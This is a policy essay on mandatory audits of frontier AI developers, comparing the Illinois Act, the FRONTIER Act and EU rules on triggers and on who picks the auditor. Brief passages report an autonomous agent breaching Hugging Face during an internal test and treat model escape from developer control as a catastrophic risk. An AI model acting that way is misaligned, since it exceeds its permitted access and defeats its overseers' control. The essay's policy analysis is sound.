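# Mandatory independent audits of AI developers: who must be audited, and who chooses the auditor

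## What an audit mandate has to decide

In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether an organisation meets stated requirements and signs a report of its findings. The familiar example is a financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's accounts, and shareholders and lenders who never see the ledgers rely on the accountant's signature. Some legislatures have ordered similar audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and others are considering it. Any such law has to settle which companies must be audited and who chooses the auditor.

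Every audit involves three parties: the organisation being audited (the auditee), the auditor, and the people who rely on the report. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who rely on it. They cannot check for themselves, because a developer keeps its security arrangements, its unreleased models and many of its test results confidential, often for good reason, and few outsiders could interpret them anyway. The auditor sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It argues for such audits, and some of its nearly fifty authors work at organisations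 that test or certify AI and could expect business from a mandate.

### Compliance, adequacy and testing

The word "audit" covers at least three different jobs in AI policy. Many large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they look for in a new model, how they test for them and how they respond to bad results. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above 60%. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer ran the test and held back any model that scored above the limit. An adequacy auditor assesses whether 60% is a sensible threshold and whether the test measures the danger at all. A model tester questions the model directly and reports what it can do.

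A company can comply with its own framework even when the framework is inadequate. For example, raising a threshold from 60% to 95% makes the framework much easier to follow.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, requires a compliance audit. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including the security of unreleased models, the response to safety incidents and the risks from models used only internally. The Act defines catastrophic risk, in outline, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. But the developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially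 complied" with its framework, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, meaning its procedures for making sure staff follow its rules. The audit has some force because the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, but a lax framework is much harder to break.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the AI developers that spend the most to have the adequacy of their safeguards judged, as well as their compliance. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, all large frontier developers would undergo an annual compliance audit. The very large ones would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body, to assess continually whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels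 of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This sets no fixed limit on risk, so the more good a verifier expects from a model, the more danger it can accept. The verifier also has to weigh hoped-for benefits, such as new medicines, against improbable disasters. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

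Model testing is narrower than either. A test may show that a model gives dangerous help to a novice, but not whether thieves could copy the model from the company's servers or whether managers overruled the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, and they warn against drawing conclusions about a company from one of its components. They also grade audits at four assurance levels, the lowest of which corresponds to the best of current practice. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. If they are right, a legislature that orders audits today will get an opinion that still depends in part on the company's honesty.

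### Why a mandate needs both a trigger and a selection rule

An audit mandate has to set a trigger, which determines which organisations must be audited, and a selection rule, which determines who picks the auditor. If lawmakers get either one wrong, the mandate can lose its whole benefit, even if the other is right.

Suppose a state has five developers whose models could do serious harm, and an audit law that covers only these five. The law lets each developer choose its own auditor. The developer that worries the state most hires a consultancy that already earns most of its income from that developer. The consultancy reads the developer's framework, interviews two managers and signs a clean report without opening the test logs. That report may be worse than none, because insurers and customers will be less cautious.

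Even an excellent rule for selecting auditors fails if developers can avoid the mandate. A public agency could assign auditors by lot from a licensed pool and pay them out of a levy, so that no developer can reward a friendly one. But if the mandate applies based only on the revenue of the legal entity that trains the model, a developer can escape the audit by moving training into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

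The Illinois General Assembly guarded against at least the crude forms of both tricks. The Act combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and it bars a developer from hiring an auditor when either has a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### The law in December 2026

Nine instruments matter most for frontier AI. They differ in legal force, and several that people call AI safety laws don't require audits.

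| Instrument | Status | Trigger type | Who picks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Law; audits from 2028 | Compute and revenue | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill, under revision | Compute, revenue and AI spending | Developer; licensed verifier for the top tier |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Compute and revenue | No audit duty |
| California SB 813 | Bill of the 2025–26 session; outcome unconfirmed | Developer volunteers | Developer, from state-designated verifiers |
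| California AB 1405 | Bill of the 2025–26 session; outcome unconfirmed | Work as an AI auditor | No audit duty; rules for auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Compute and revenue | No audit duty |
| EU Digital Services Act | Law, in force | User numbers | Platform |
| EU AI Act | Law, in force in stages | Type of use; compute for general-purpose models | Usually the provider, for some high-risk systems; no audit duty for general-purpose models |
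| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Signature | No legal rule |

Five of the nine are binding law: the Illinois Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the two European regulations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an outside check. Even if enacted, SB 813 and AB 1405 would not require frontier developers to be audited. SB 813 would let developers seek certification voluntarily, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. The White House Accord mentions an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. But the six technology companies that signed it did so voluntarily, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and no court could enforce it against them.

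Three binding instruments require some form of outside examination. Auditors already work under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines. The AI Act requires an outside assessor for certain high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Only Illinois has enacted an audit duty specifically for frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly set the duty to begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

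Those who rely on an Illinois audit will see only a redacted report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must redact it and publish the redacted copy with a summary. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes so far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for a company above the Act's revenue threshold.

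### The FRONTIER Act since July

The federal bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much broader 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, meaning that federal law would have displaced them. It already provided for independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

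The two sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill and introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. By then, Trahan and Obernolte had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk matters that the bill regulates. According to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September.

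OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's third-party audit provision at a roundtable with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. The provision is demanding because it has an outside body judge whether a company's safety protocols are good enough. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. The company has therefore accepted outside judgement in principle, but has not committed to any position on penalties, emergency orders or the fate of state law.

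In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her changes include new disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of the new version and promised that the full text would follow, according to the notice carried by Targeted News Service. H.R. 9925 lapses when the present Congress ends in early January, so the bill must be reintroduced to advance any further.

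### Preemption against equivalence

The July bill and the Illinois Act deal with overlapping audit rules in opposite ways. Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and procurement rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (now Public Act 104-0538) as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing statutes. On that office's reading, the bill would eliminate the only frontier audit duty in American law before the first audit took place.

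Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets federal rules stand in for state ones on conditions that the state polices. The emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet four tests:

- the federal text sets incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter;
- it need not require reports to Illinois itself;
- it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way;
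- it requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

A developer may then declare that it will comply through the federal law. Illinois treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and treats a failure to meet that standard as a violation of Illinois law. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit clause word for word could arguably fail the fourth test of equivalence, because the Illinois audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in another section.

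The two approaches differ on a developer that exceeds Illinois's revenue threshold but spends too little on AI to count as large under the federal bill. The July text would exempt that developer from any audit, while Section 17 would leave it subject to one, because a federal law that doesn't require the developer to be audited can't substitute for a law that does.

Trahan's November summary moves towards the Illinois position. It proposes what Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. The outlet's companion piece, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. Under the July tiers, Illinois requires audits of some companies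 that the federal bill would not, while the federal bill would require audits of the very largest to answer a harder question. A court that compared the two laws as wholes could rule either way. If it compared them clause by clause, parts of both might stand, and the biggest developers could face two audits.

Industry objects to that outcome because inconsistent rules are costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it has little bearing on an audit rule for a handful of very large firms. Rep. Jay Obernolte wants "clear rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan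 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The simpler and stronger argument for consistent rules is that two audits of one framework under slightly different definitions would use up scarce auditors for little gain.

State lawmakers answer that Congress has yet to pass anything. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate at which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year bar on state action, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft included that time limit, but the summary of the July bill gives no end date for its preemption clause. That strengthens his objection, because if the federal trigger or the federal rule on choosing auditors proved faulty, no state could fix it until Congress acted again.

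## Revenue and spending as triggers

The Illinois Act and the federal FRONTIER Act both use a compute test to limit their scope to developers of frontier models, then use financial figures to decide which of those developers need an audit. The Illinois Act uses one year of revenue, while the FRONTIER Act uses three years of revenue and three years of spending on AI. The results differ most for companies that spend heavily before they have anything to sell and for big companies that earn most of their money outside AI.

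### The Illinois revenue test

The Illinois General Assembly defined a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the developer's parent companies, its subsidiaries and any sister companies under the same control. A large frontier developer must retain an auditor every year. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a developer can qualify while making a loss.

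The duty to retain an auditor begins on 1 January 2028, and a company that already earns billions will need one from that date. A company that grows past the threshold later gets 90 days from the date it first qualifies. Suppose a startup has trained a frontier model, and its revenue rises from $300 million in 2027 to $700 million in 2028. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the startup doesn't qualify until 1 January 2029 and must retain an auditor from 1 April. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public could wait much longer for a report.

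The threshold will matter a year before the first audits. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with Illinois's emergency management agency to operate a frontier model in the state. The agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which should show who accepts that they are above the threshold. Those developers must also pay the whole cost of administering the Act, divided pro rata. If only five or six companies file, each will pay a substantial share.

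### The two federal tiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has two financial tiers, each with a revenue threshold and a spending threshold that a developer must both meet. A developer is large, and needs an annual compliance audit, if it has more than $50 million in gross revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. It is very large, and also needs continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion. All four figures are totals for the developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. The lower revenue threshold averages under $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the Illinois figure, and the lower spending threshold averages about $333 million a year.

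A developer would redo this calculation on the first day of every month, so the federal test responds faster than the Illinois one when a company grows. Suppose a laboratory that has recently spent $2 billion on AI launches its first product in January 2029 and earns $100 million a month. On 1 February its revenue over the past 36 months is $100 million, and it qualifies as large. If the bill had been law for a year by then, the laboratory would need an auditor by early May. In Illinois it would qualify on 1 January 2030, based on its 2029 revenue of $1.2 billion, and would need an auditor from 1 April 2030, about eleven months after the federal deadline.

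The long window also keeps a developer in the tier after it cuts spending. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion on AI evenly over 2029 and nothing afterward. Its 36-month total stays at or above $1 billion until March 2032. If it keeps earning some revenue, it needs audits for more than two years after it stopped development, which seems right for a company whose old models are still in use. Under the Illinois test, one year of low revenue ends the duty, so a developer whose revenue drops to $490 million in 2030 owes no audit in 2031, even if it is still running the same models.

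### How the federal threshold changed

The federal sponsors began with a test close to Illinois's. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that their June discussion draft applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of $500 million or more. He says it would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, and cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who thought these provisions drew on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A failed Utah bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), placed its heaviest duties on developers that met the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million a year. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the June draft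 would have required companies above its revenue threshold to undergo an IVO audit twice a year.

By July the single threshold had become two tiers. The revenue needed to trigger any audit fell from $500 million in one year to just over $50 million in three years, which brought in smaller companies with big research budgets. A new spending test exempted companies with high revenue but modest AI programmes. Very large developers still needed an IVO report at least every six months, while large developers needed only a lighter annual compliance audit.

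The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives no reason for the change. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the bill, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That is an argument for having tiers, but it doesn't explain why spending should define them or why the revenue requirement fell so far. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, thanked the sponsors for making "substantive improvements" to the draft but didn't mention the thresholds in its statement.

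Section 3 of the bill gives a better clue to the sponsors' thinking. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them, and the official would have to set them so that they cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude those whose activities don't. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte likewise calls the framework "risk-based" while describing its tiers as based on the size of the developer. The sponsors therefore seem to treat money as a stand-in for danger. The tiers depend only on compute and money, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do.

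Trahan's rewrite may change these numbers, but its full text was still unreleased on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What revenue and spending stand for

A legislature might choose revenue as a trigger because it indicates whether a company can pay for an audit. Audits take up skilled people's time at both the auditor and the company, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford that. Revenue is also a rough guide to how many people a fault in a company's product would harm, because companies that sell more usually have more customers.

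But reach has little to do with the dangers these two texts describe. The catastrophic risks in both include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, which could happen with a single customer, and a model escaping its developer's control, which could happen before it has any customers.

Spending is a closer measure of a developer's capacity than revenue. A developer that has put $1 billion into AI has probably bought the chips and hired the researchers needed for a highly capable model, whether or not it has sold anything. The connection is loose, because money wasted on failed training runs counts in full and a developer with a cheaper method could build an equally capable model for less. But a company that can spend $1 billion on development can also afford an audit.

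If so, the federal revenue test seems to add little in the lower tier. A company with a real business that spends $333 million a year on AI will almost always have at least $17 million a year in revenue, so the test exempts only laboratories that spend that much and sell very little. Some of these might be charities or research consortia that lawmakers want to spare the expense of an audit, but their models could be as dangerous as anyone else's.

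### Four hypothetical developers

The table below applies the tests to four invented developers. Each has trained a frontier model and has had steady revenue and spending for three years. The figures include affiliates, and those for spending are 36-month totals.

| Developer | Revenue, preceding calendar year | Revenue, preceding 36 months | AI development spending, preceding 36 months | Illinois Act | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
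|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research laboratory | None | None | $3 billion | No audit | No audit | No audit |
| B: startup | $20 million | $60 million | $1 billion | No audit | No audit | Annual compliance audit |
| C: software company | $600 million | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion | Annual compliance audit | IVO audit twice a year | No audit |
| D: conglomerate | $400 billion | $1.2 trillion | $8 billion | Annual compliance audit | IVO audit twice a year | Annual compliance audit |

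Developer A meets none of the tests, although it has spent more on AI than B and C combined. B and C have spent almost the same amount, yet the federal bill would require an audit only of B, and Illinois requires one only of C. D has more than enough revenue for the top federal tier, but its spending is $2 billion below the threshold, so no IVO would judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The periods matter as much as the amounts. If C spent $0.9 billion every year instead of over three years, its 36-month total would be $2.7 billion, and it would need a federal compliance audit. If D spent $8 billion every year, its total would be $24 billion, and it would need an IVO. A would still need neither at $3 billion a year.

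### Laboratories without revenue

A laboratory like A can run on investors' money for years and use its best model only for its own research. The danger then comes from theft of the model, misuse by staff, or the model's behaviour inside the company. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and the federal bill would have IVOs examine a developer's internal use of its models. Yet under both texts, a laboratory that sells nothing would not have to be audited. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but only after they occurred.

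A's position under the federal bill also depends on what counts as "gross revenues", which neither text defines. A laboratory that keeps $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest receives $40 million a year, or $120 million over 36 months. If interest counts as revenue, A meets the $50 million revenue test even if it has never had a customer. Congress could define the term, but it would do better to drop the revenue test from the lower tier and rely on spending.

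### Revenue from other businesses

Illinois makes the opposite mistake with conglomerates. Suppose a supermarket group with $50 billion in sales trains one frontier model for $150 million and uses it only in its own offices. The group would need an annual audit, although its grocery sales do not affect what the model can do. This seems a tolerable mistake, because the group has trained a frontier model and can easily pay an auditor.

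Combining the revenue of companies under common control produces odder results. If an investment fund controls a small laboratory, the laboratory's total includes the revenue of every other company the fund controls, while the total for an identical laboratory with many small shareholders includes only its own revenue. The federal spending test reduces this problem for the supermarket group, which would not need a federal audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI.

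Another bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), counts only revenue from the AI system itself, which excludes unrelated sales such as groceries. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill's two tests. Training the system must cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. But many companies build a model into a search engine or an office suite, and someone would have to decide how much of the advertising or subscription income came from the model.

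A test of that kind also leaves out unreleased models. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. That model had earned nothing, so the bill's revenue test would have exempted it. A company-wide test works better for unreleased models. Hendrix lists OpenAI among the companies above $500 million, and the Illinois framework and audit apply to all of a large developer's frontier models, including unreleased ones.

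### Deciding what counts as AI spending

Spending is a better guide to danger than revenue, but it is harder to measure. The FRONTIER Act counts costs that a developer pays or incurs, however it accounts for them, if they are "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. If a developer buys $2 billion of chips for training, the whole sum counts at once, even if its accounts spread the cost over five years. A single purchase could take a developer over the threshold.

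Costs that serve more than one purpose are difficult to count. Suppose an AI company pays $6 billion for a data centre and uses 40% of its capacity to train models and 60% to answer customers' queries. Serving customers isn't on the bill's list, so the company would presumably count $2.4 billion. It might argue for less if it had built the centre mainly for customers, and a regulator might argue for more if training needed the whole building at certain times. The company would also have to divide the salaries of engineers who work on both research and products. If a cloud provider supplied computing in return for shares, the company would have to put a price on computing it hadn't bought with cash.

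The definition also covers all AI, not just frontier models, so money spent on driverless cars or warehouse robots counts. Developer C, at $0.9 billion, could enter the lower federal tier by spending another $100 million on fraud-detection software, even though its frontier model would be no more dangerous.

Section 3 lists the regulations that the Commerce Department official must or may write, and none of them sets a method for attributing spending. Each developer would therefore calculate its own total, and one that arrived at $980 million would not register as large. The bill requires developers that do register to supply only names, addresses, owners and contacts, not revenue or spending figures, so the official would have little information for checking a total just under the threshold. Illinois has a milder form of this problem because revenue is a standard entry in company accounts.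 But private companies generally don't have to publish their revenue, and a developer that believes it is below $500 million files no disclosure statement.

Lawmakers could require every frontier developer to report its figures each year, whether or not it thinks it needs an audit. They could also borrow the Kill Switch Act's use of cloud prices. Anyone who knows which chips a training run used, and for how long, can estimate its cost without seeing the developer's accounts. That method leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but it would give a regulator a minimum to compare with the developer's own figure.

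### Affiliates and control

Whether an affiliate's revenue counts depends on the meaning of "control", which neither text defines. A majority shareholder clearly has control. It is less clear whether a cloud company does if it owns 35% of a laboratory, supplies all its computing and can veto its biggest decisions. If it does, the laboratory must add the cloud company's revenue to its own and passes the Illinois threshold at once. If it doesn't, the laboratory counts only its own revenue, and investors have a reason to stay just short of whatever courts decide control is.

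Illinois will collect some evidence on ownership. A privately held large developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has in the past five years. But a laboratory doesn't have to file the list if it has decided that it has no affiliates and is too small on its own to count as a large developer.

Companies could also separate the business that trains a model from the business that sells it. Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model and licenses it for $40 million a year to a separately controlled company, which sells access for $2 billion a year. Neither would need an audit in Illinois, because the laboratory's revenue is far below $500 million and the seller, having trained nothing, is not a frontier developer. The exception would be if the Attorney General can treat the two as one developer under the Act's definition of a "person", which includes a "group of persons acting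 in concert". The federal bill handles this case better, because the licence fees come to $120 million over 36 months and the laboratory would therefore need a compliance audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI.

The federal definition of an affiliate has a plainer defect, because read literally it leaves out a parent company that owns its laboratory directly. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled that way, whereas the Illinois General Assembly wrote "directly or indirectly". Suppose a parent earns $10 billion a year from AI services, and its wholly owned laboratory trains the models, spends $4 billion over 36 months and has no income except capital from the parent. Under the federal wording, the laboratory has no revenue and does not have to be audited, but if a holding company stood between the two, the parent's revenue would count and the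 laboratory would be large.

A court might well reject that reading of the bill, because direct ownership is the most ordinary form of control and the purpose of counting affiliates is obvious. But Trahan could remove the doubt by copying the Illinois definition into her rewrite.

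## Training compute as a trigger

The revenue and spending tests apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act both define such a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and set the threshold at 10^26. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, and attaches different duties to it. Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a threshold that covers models with a dangerous ability today may not cover new models with that ability in two years.

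### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, usually a word or part of a word, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a rule of thumb:

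training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13), or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just over the US threshold. With 33 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.9 × 10^25, and the model would not count as a frontier model.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters in total but used 500 billion for each token, the estimate would still be 1.02 × 10^26. Using the total would give an estimate four times as high. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use all of them for every token.

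A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose the same developer has 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the figure the Commission uses for the H100 chip, and achieves 40% of it. The chips perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 1.02 × 10^26 in about 60 days.

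The Commission accepts any method that a provider believes is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true value behind an estimate of 1.02 × 10^26 could be anywhere from 7.1 × 10^25 to 1.33 × 10^26, so the difference between 33 and 34 trillion tokens is well within the error. Neither US text prescribes a method or a margin.

### What counts towards the total

Developers train a model in stages. They pre-train it on a huge and varied body of text, then fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Both US definitions add up the compute used in all these stages. If they counted only pre-training, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, then release a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations without having to be audited.

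The US definitions are less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 5 × 10^24. The student may have much of the teacher's ability, but it falls far below the threshold unless the teacher's training counts too. A regulator could argue that the student is a modification of the teacher, but that argument is hard to sustain if the student is a separate model with its own parameters.

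The European Commission's guidelines cover distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. They count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that produced them. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a provider's distilled version of its own model may share the original's legal status, while a rival's distilled copy would be judged on its own compute.

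The law is also unclear about models built on another firm's work. Suppose a software company with $600 million in revenue downloads a free model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it with 10^23 more. The result is a frontier model, because the definition includes the original training run. But the Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model "using computing power" above the threshold, and the company itself used a thousandth of that amount. If a court counts the original run, the company needs an annual audit after a small adjustment to someone else's model. If it doesn't, a company could put 9 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning into a powerful free model without needing an audit.

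Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies another's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is in the EU's top risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

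No training-compute threshold counts the computing a model uses to answer questions after its release. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when given more computing to do so. A customer who allows ten times as much computing per answer may get a noticeably more capable system, but its training compute stays the same.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

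The top class in the EU's AI Act is general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*, current text). The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Suppose a company plans a model that will take 1.4 × 10^25 operations to train. Under the guidelines, it should make that estimate before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. In the notification, the company gives the figure and explains how it was calculated. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total compute, because later fine-tuning could push the model above it.

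The company can try to rebut the presumption, for example by submitting forecast test scores which suggest that the model will be well behind the leaders. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to leave the class. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the extra duties end, but the company must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

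The standard is relative to the most advanced models, so as those models improve, rebuttal should become easier for the developer of a model just over the compute threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. These include parameter count, the size or quality of the training data and training compute, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The power to designate could reach a distilled or unusually efficient model that the US definitions would miss, provided that the Commission learns about it.

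Providers of models in the class must test the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, but these duties do not include an independent audit. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules, although models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

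### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

The nearest European equivalent is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code is voluntary, but that a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

Signatories of the Code commit to having independent external evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. The company must give them adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

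Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other known reason to expect a material increase in risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment.

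The other exception applies when a company began looking for a qualified evaluator early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't find one. It can then go ahead without one if it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is generous while qualified evaluators are scarce, since a company that would rather avoid an outside test has little reason to search hard.

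Even without the exceptions, this is model testing and not the compliance audit that Illinois requires.

### Why lawmakers choose compute

The best case for using training compute as a trigger is practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons. Research on "scaling laws" has found that models generally become more capable as training compute grows. Developers can estimate compute before they train a model and know it before they release one. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that supplied the chips, can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold limits the rules to well-funded developers.

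For audits, the most important advantage of a compute trigger is that it can apply from the start of training, before a model has any customers. The US texts cover developers that have only "initiated" the training of a frontier model. However, the financial tests exempt laboratories without enough revenue, which removes part of this advantage.

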